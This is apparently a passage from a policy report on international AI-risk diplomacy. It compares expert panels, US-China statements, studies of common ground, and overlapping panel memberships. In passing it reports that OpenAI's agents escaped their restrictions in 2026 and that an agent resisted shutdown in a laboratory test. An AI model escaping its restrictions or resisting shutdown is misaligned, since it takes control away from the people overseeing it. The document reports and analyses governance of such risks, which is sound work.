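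The Lima statement is specific enough that a state would clearly violate it by letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch, although outsiders might never find out. It is also the only text on AI risks that the leaders of two rival nuclear powers have accepted in person. But the United States had already adopted the policy, China gave up nothing it is known to have wanted, and no institution or procedure followed. Unlike the 2019 principles, the statement rules something out, but it falls short of a substantive agreement.

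## What made agreement possible

In the spring of 2026, 40 experts of 37 nationalities, including Chinese, Russians and Americans, took about three months to agree on a report about AI. That November, diplomats who had discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. People who organise or study such bodies usually explain the difference by features of the process, such as who speaks, who hosts or what the text leaves out. Comparing the cases can test these explanations only roughly, because there are about ten and many share several features.

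| Condition | Agreements reached with it | Agreements reached without it |
|---|---|---|
| Members speak only for themselves | WHO guidance, UN Scientific Panel's report, IDAIS statements, Singapore Consensus | UNESCO recommendation, Geneva report on autonomous weapons |
| Narrow question | OECD definition of AI, Lima statement on nuclear weapons | UNESCO recommendation, UN Scientific Panel's report |
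| Neutral host | Singapore Consensus | IDAIS statements in Beijing and Shanghai, *International AI Safety Report* |
| No legal force | All of them | None |
| Hardest subject left out | UN Scientific Panel's report, Singapore Consensus | IDAIS statements, Geneva report |
| Members may disagree with parts | UN Scientific Panel's report, Singapore Consensus | IDAIS statements, Geneva report |
| Danger from third parties | IDAIS London statement | OECD principles, UNESCO recommendation |

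### Who speaks and where they meet

Some panels have kept going after governments disagreed because their members serve in a personal capacity, whereas officials under government instructions would have had to leave. American researchers kept writing the *International AI Safety Report* after their government declined to back it. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, the two Americans on the UN Scientific Panel, serve on it although the United States voted against appointing the members.

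But delegates acting on government instructions can also agree, as UNESCO's member states did in 2021 and the Geneva group did in September 2026. They took longer and weakened the experts' wording, but governments then had to answer for the result. Experts who speak for themselves agree faster partly because they commit fewer people. Their independence also varies, since a scientist at a state laboratory or a large company may hesitate to sign something their employer rejects.

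A neutral host seems to matter more to governments than to scientists. Singapore attracted employees of competing Chinese and American companies, and its good relations with both countries probably helped. But Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines in Beijing, and China nominated an adviser to a report that the British government commissioned and staffed. Governments also disagree about which hosts are neutral. American officials objected that authoritarian states might influence the UN, while most other governments consider the UN the natural place to meet. Switzerland's neutrality did not soften Russia's position in Geneva.

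### What the experts were asked

The Lima statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, is one sentence long and covers one subject. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, thinks the harder geopolitical questions need small groups of countries with a narrow agenda (*Interview with Saad Siddiqui*, Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Fudan University, Shanghai, 2026). International rules on civil aviation and nuclear safety also started with limited, practical measures.

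UNESCO's recommendation is the best evidence against this view. It covers everything from museums to mass surveillance, and 193 states adopted it. A broad text gives every delegation something it wants, while a narrow one may offer nothing to countries with other main concerns. Experts at a July 2024 meeting held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and an Oxford institute concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. They thought the requirements conflicted too much, because worldwide political support depends on including many countries.

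The Geneva group also had a narrow question, but its talks stalled because Russia and the United States had a great deal to lose. A narrow agenda therefore helps only if the powerful states can accept the outcome.

Governments have had the clearest success in reaching agreement when they left out the hardest subject. Excluding military AI made it easier for China, Russia and the United States to allow the UN panel to be created, but it also means the panel cannot examine one of the uses that worry experts most. The Singapore scientists avoided arguments about regulation by discussing only research. Participants in the private dialogues discussed loss of control and weapons of mass destruction and still agreed within days, which was possible because none of them would have to carry out what they wrote.

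### What agreement costs a member

None of the texts were binding when negotiators agreed on them, so comparing them cannot show how much the lack of legal force mattered. The negotiating records give better evidence. At UNESCO, delegates settled disputes by pointing out that the text was voluntary, while in Geneva states argued hardest over words that might lead to a binding treaty.

But at the UN, the United States opposed even a panel without any power. Its delegate argued that advanced technologies will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations. A government may oppose advice if it expects the advice to become rules later. There is some reason to expect this, since European legislators put the OECD's voluntary definition of AI into a binding law.

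Rules that let members disagree with parts of a text have a similar effect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish on time because no member had to endorse every sentence, but readers cannot tell how many members supported a finding. The scientists' dialogues have no such rule, but participants can refuse to sign, which is possible because nobody appointed them.

Forbidding partial dissent does not get rid of it. The Geneva delegates all accepted one text, but Russia and Türkiye then recorded interpretations that left them free to do as they liked. The rules of the *International AI Safety Report* offer a better compromise. A government's adviser who still objects at the end can have the objection printed, which tells readers more than a broad consensus with undisclosed limits.

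### A danger from somebody else

Rivals can more easily agree to stop a third party than to limit each other. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The scientists who met in London a month earlier had also focused on criminals and terrorists. Because they focused on third parties, neither the officials nor the scientists needed to settle what the two governments might do to each other.

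The argument works better for biology than for hacking. Few governments would admit to wanting terrorists to have a new pathogen, but states themselves use AI in cyberattacks and may see one another as the main threat. A shared danger is also not enough on its own. When OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions in the summer of 2026, scientists and company heads called within months for joint incident reporting, but governments had not set it up by December.

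Agreement does not require a common danger either. The OECD's members agreed on principles in 2019 largely because they all wanted to profit from AI and already had similar policies. The cases suggest that how much a text would burden its most powerful participants matters more than any feature of the process. Most of the seven conditions help by reducing that burden, which also tends to produce texts that lead to less change.

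### Haas's theory of expert communities

Power and cost alone do not explain why governments consult experts. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave an explanation in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical goal. Its members need not be natural scientists.

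Specialists gain influence when officials do not understand a technical problem and so may not know what their own country's interest is. A minister who has never heard that a gas destroys the ozone layer has no view on whether to ban it. Specialists explain the causes and consequences, and the minister works out from this what the country stands to lose. Some of the specialists then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. If the same thing happens in several countries, their governments begin to want compatible policies.

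Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the theory to nuclear arms control, arguing that an American community of experts played a key part in creating an understanding of it that other countries came to share. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories about how one might start. Governments are in a similar position with loss of control over AI, because they have seen incidents but no catastrophe, and what they fear depends largely on whose explanation they accept.

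Haas also set limits to the theory. G. John Ikenberry's study in the same issue covered the economic settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concluded from it that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. How far states follow experts still depends strongly on how power is distributed between them.

The theory predicts that AI experts will shape definitions and lists of risks more than limits on weapons, and this is roughly what has happened. The OECD's definition of AI entered American and European law. Participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the *International AI Safety Report*'s division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects now appears in Chinese AI law. In Geneva, by contrast, the two states that led the rewriting removed safeguards that specialists had recommended.

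The theory also fits AI less well because the experts do not form one community. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about what the dangers are and what counts as evidence for them. When an agent resists shutdown in a laboratory test, one scientist is alarmed while another sees an engineering fault. The participants in the private dialogues come closest to Haas's definition. The UN chose its panel for variety, and Mexico's delegate praised the balance of its disciplines and regions. Such a panel can speak for more people, but by Haas's reasoning it will find it harder to persuade governments to accept one explanation.

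The United States is a difficult case for the theory. It has more of the leading AI companies than any other country and many of the best-known researchers, yet its government has done the most to distance itself from the UN's experts. Ignorance cannot explain this, because American officials appear to have a settled view that their interest is to stay ahead.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised most research on these communities for looking narrowly at scientists and at single cases. Her criticism suggests that the lawyers and officers who have met in Geneva for years may be a more influential community on military AI than any group of computer scientists.

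### Studies of overlap between rivals

Researchers have tried to measure the common ground that experts can build on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or kind of regulation each discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. Two of the researchers then separately judged how closely the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

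| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; testing, including simulated attacks |
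| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

On governance, the two sides agreed most about matters that imposed little burden, and least about liability and limits on computing power, which would cost companies money or restrict what they could build.

People can also use the same words to mean different things. An American order treated the risk of chemical weapons as a matter of how much help a model gives beyond what the internet already offers. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it put in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. American companies promised independent testing as a good thing in itself, while Alibaba suggested an outside tester for firms that could not do the work themselves.

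The sample weakens the comparison more than the paper's cautious wording suggests. About 85 per cent of the American passages (161 of 189) came from government agencies and the White House, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI supplied much of this material. Almost half of the Chinese passages (115 of 241) came from companies. So the study partly compares a former American president's policies with Chinese technology companies' documents. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, after the researchers had finished their analysis. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that parts of American policy have continued, such as export controls on chips and an interest in technical standards.

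#### Which research rivals could share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether working with a rival in each of four areas of safety research would make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They reached their answers through argument rather than experiment.

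They judged two areas the easiest. One was verification, which means checking whether a claim about an AI system or data centre is true. It need not reveal much, because inspectors confirm something the other side has already said. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries allowed each other's aircraft to photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival might still hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool to cheat later. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying people to find faults.

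Shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, were also easier to agree on because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Joint evaluations were harder because a rival could use the testers' methods to improve its own models, although safety institutes in friendly countries already carry them out together. Shared computing facilities carry a similar risk, because nobody can guarantee that a rival will use them only for safety research.

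A Cold War precedent supports this argument. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important. AI safety methods are usually harder to separate from the rest of the system.

#### The claim that governments are converging

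In a 2026 report, the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation in Mumbai, compared the AI policies of the United States and China with those of the European Union and smaller AI powers such as Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*. The group found growing attention to the same four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

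ICT4Peace reported from the launch that the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, argues countries could also agree to examine any model trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, test it before release and keep a register of dangerous incidents. The group wants a global compact limited to extreme risks, so that countries can keep their different laws on everything else.

The evidence for convergence combines very different kinds of measures. For the United States, it includes state laws, a draft bill, and a June 2026 order requesting up to 30 days' early access to developers' models but ruling out compulsory licensing. For China and the Emirates, it includes frameworks written by a laboratory and a company. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which co-hosted the launch, published an article saying that Brazil had passed a law, but the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential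 Convergence* (2026) describes Brazil as still developing legislation. The calculation threshold also has a weakness, because a developer that learns to train strong models with less computing power will fall below it.

Comparing documents is a good way to show that two sides recognise the same risks, so that a meeting need not begin with definitions, but it cannot show which risks a government would make sacrifices to reduce or whether officials enforce what they publish. Texts also change; a Chinese standards committee, for example, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard and removed the reference from a later draft.

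Similar wording may also come from copying, since Tencent's policy paper discusses American tests of models. Copying can be the start of real agreement or only politeness towards foreign readers. Governments write international declarations for each other, so these show what governments are willing to say in front of other governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the Bletchley Declaration, in which both governments acknowledged risks of misuse and loss of control, alongside much stronger warnings from the scientists' dialogues, which show what some of the two countries' scientists believed.

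### People who sit on several panels

Four of the bodies publish their members' names, so anyone can count the people who belong to more than one. The count below includes everyone whom Bengio and colleagues list as chair, writer or adviser of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and the advisers on the UK government's list of July 2025, whom governments and international organisations had nominated. It also includes the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel, named by the United Nations, the 39 people listed in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. It leaves out reviewers and secretariat staff.

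| Bodies | People on both |
|---|---|
| Safety Report and UN Scientific Panel | Yoshua Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf |
| Safety Report and UN advisory body | Amandeep Gill, Hiroaki Kitano, Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake, Yi Zeng |
| Safety Report and IDAIS | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Kwan Yee Ng, Stuart Russell, Elizabeth Seger, Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang |
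| UN Scientific Panel and IDAIS | Yoshua Bengio |
| UN advisory body and IDAIS | Yi Zeng |
| UN advisory body and UN Scientific Panel | Nobody |

At least 15 people appear on two or more lists. Bengio and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appear on three. All 15 have worked on the Safety Report, so its contributors link the other bodies.

The count depends on which contributors are included. Counting reviewers would add James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the UN advisory body, and Adam Gleave, who heads the American organisation where the dialogues' secretariat began. Counting contributors to the Safety Report's first edition would add Hoda Heidari, an Iranian computer scientist who helped to write it and now sits on the UN panel. That would bring the panel's overlap with the Safety Report to five of its 40 members.

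The institutions also overlap. Several people from Mila, which helps to run the Safety Report's secretariat, contributed to the UN panel's report. People involved in these efforts also worked on the studies of common ground. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues has 22 authors, five of whom, including Bengio and Bucknall, are listed in the 2026 Safety Report. Siddiqui works for the organisation that runs the dialogues.

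People who have met for years know which words offend whom, and a Chinese scientist can suggest a compromise to an American friend without asking a ministry. This familiarity probably explains how participants in the dialogues can write a statement in two or three days. The members of the UN panel were mostly strangers at the start and had to invent their procedures while writing.

The disadvantage is that agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each panel has a one-in-five chance of endorsing a particular false claim. If two panels work independently, the chance that both endorse it is one in 25. If the second relies on the first, the chance is still one in five. The chance for real panels is somewhere in between.

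Shared sources are probably a bigger problem here than shared members. At least 35 of the UN panel's 40 members had no named role in the Safety Report, but the panel cited that report, and both relied on METR's measurements. A group that had collected its own data would offer a more independent second opinion. The two UN bodies shared no members, which is reassuring, but it also meant that the new panel began without anyone from the group that had proposed it.

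### Rival projects in 2025 and 2026

The scientists built these connections while their governments were moving apart. The United States voted against the UN panel's members, left the WHO and withdrew from the Safety Report, but it has not refused all cooperation. Treasury Secretary Bessent promised a protocol with China, and Siddiqui and colleagues identified the Treasury in 2025 as a channel for talks between the two governments. Washington appears to prefer direct talks, where it can choose the subject and smaller states have no vote.

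China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 at a conference where China's planning agency also issued an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open systems and security.

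How much the organisation will do is uncertain. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said China had so far helped other countries more by releasing AI models that anyone can download than by making diplomatic commitments. The organisation could provide useful training and equipment, but it may have no influence on safety because no Western country belongs to it.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, which had 24 members after its June 2026 summit. Some smaller countries see no need to choose between it and the UN's process. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created the Scientific Panel, El Salvador co-chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and both joined Pax Silica that June.

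Developing countries mainly want access to the technology. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the developing countries and China about including them fairly, and China's own delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Siddiqui, speaking for himself in the Fudan interview, separates access from the control of advanced models. He says many powerful models are free to download, but countries lack the data centres and networks to run them. An agreement on dangerous capabilities will not provide that infrastructure.

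Rich countries worry about access as well. After the US government held back an Anthropic model in the summer of 2026, many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they could keep using American models.

The Strategic Foresight Group suggests using these concerns to make AI safer. Countries that import AI could require safety tests as a condition of sale, especially if several large markets did so together. Governments would then have a reason to discuss safety and access at the same time. But a small country that badly needs cheap AI has little bargaining power and may accept an untested model from whichever side offers one.

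### When governments diverge

Scientists have so far continued to agree despite disputes between their governments. The second Singapore Consensus came out after the United States had turned against the UN panel, and it had more Chinese companies among its contributors than the first. The private dialogues also continued, with the London meeting in April 2026. Personal ties and a long history of joint research help. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 Americans working on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

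Influence on policy has lasted less well. Participants in the July 2026 discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as incidents involving downloadable models. The scientists had proposed text on many such problems, but the two governments were not using it.

In Haas's theory, experts' ideas can have a delayed effect because they can last in institutions after the balance of power that produced them has changed. The safety institutes in several countries might preserve the scientists' work until governments want it, and so might the UN panel if it survives the General Assembly's review in 2027.

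Governments can also interrupt contact between researchers in different countries. Universities already ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and American export rules limit what they may share. Officials have good reasons for some of these checks, because safety research on weapons or hacking can reveal secrets. Much tighter rules would make joint statements and research agendas much harder to write, though most American work on AI safety would continue, since most of it has no foreign co-author.
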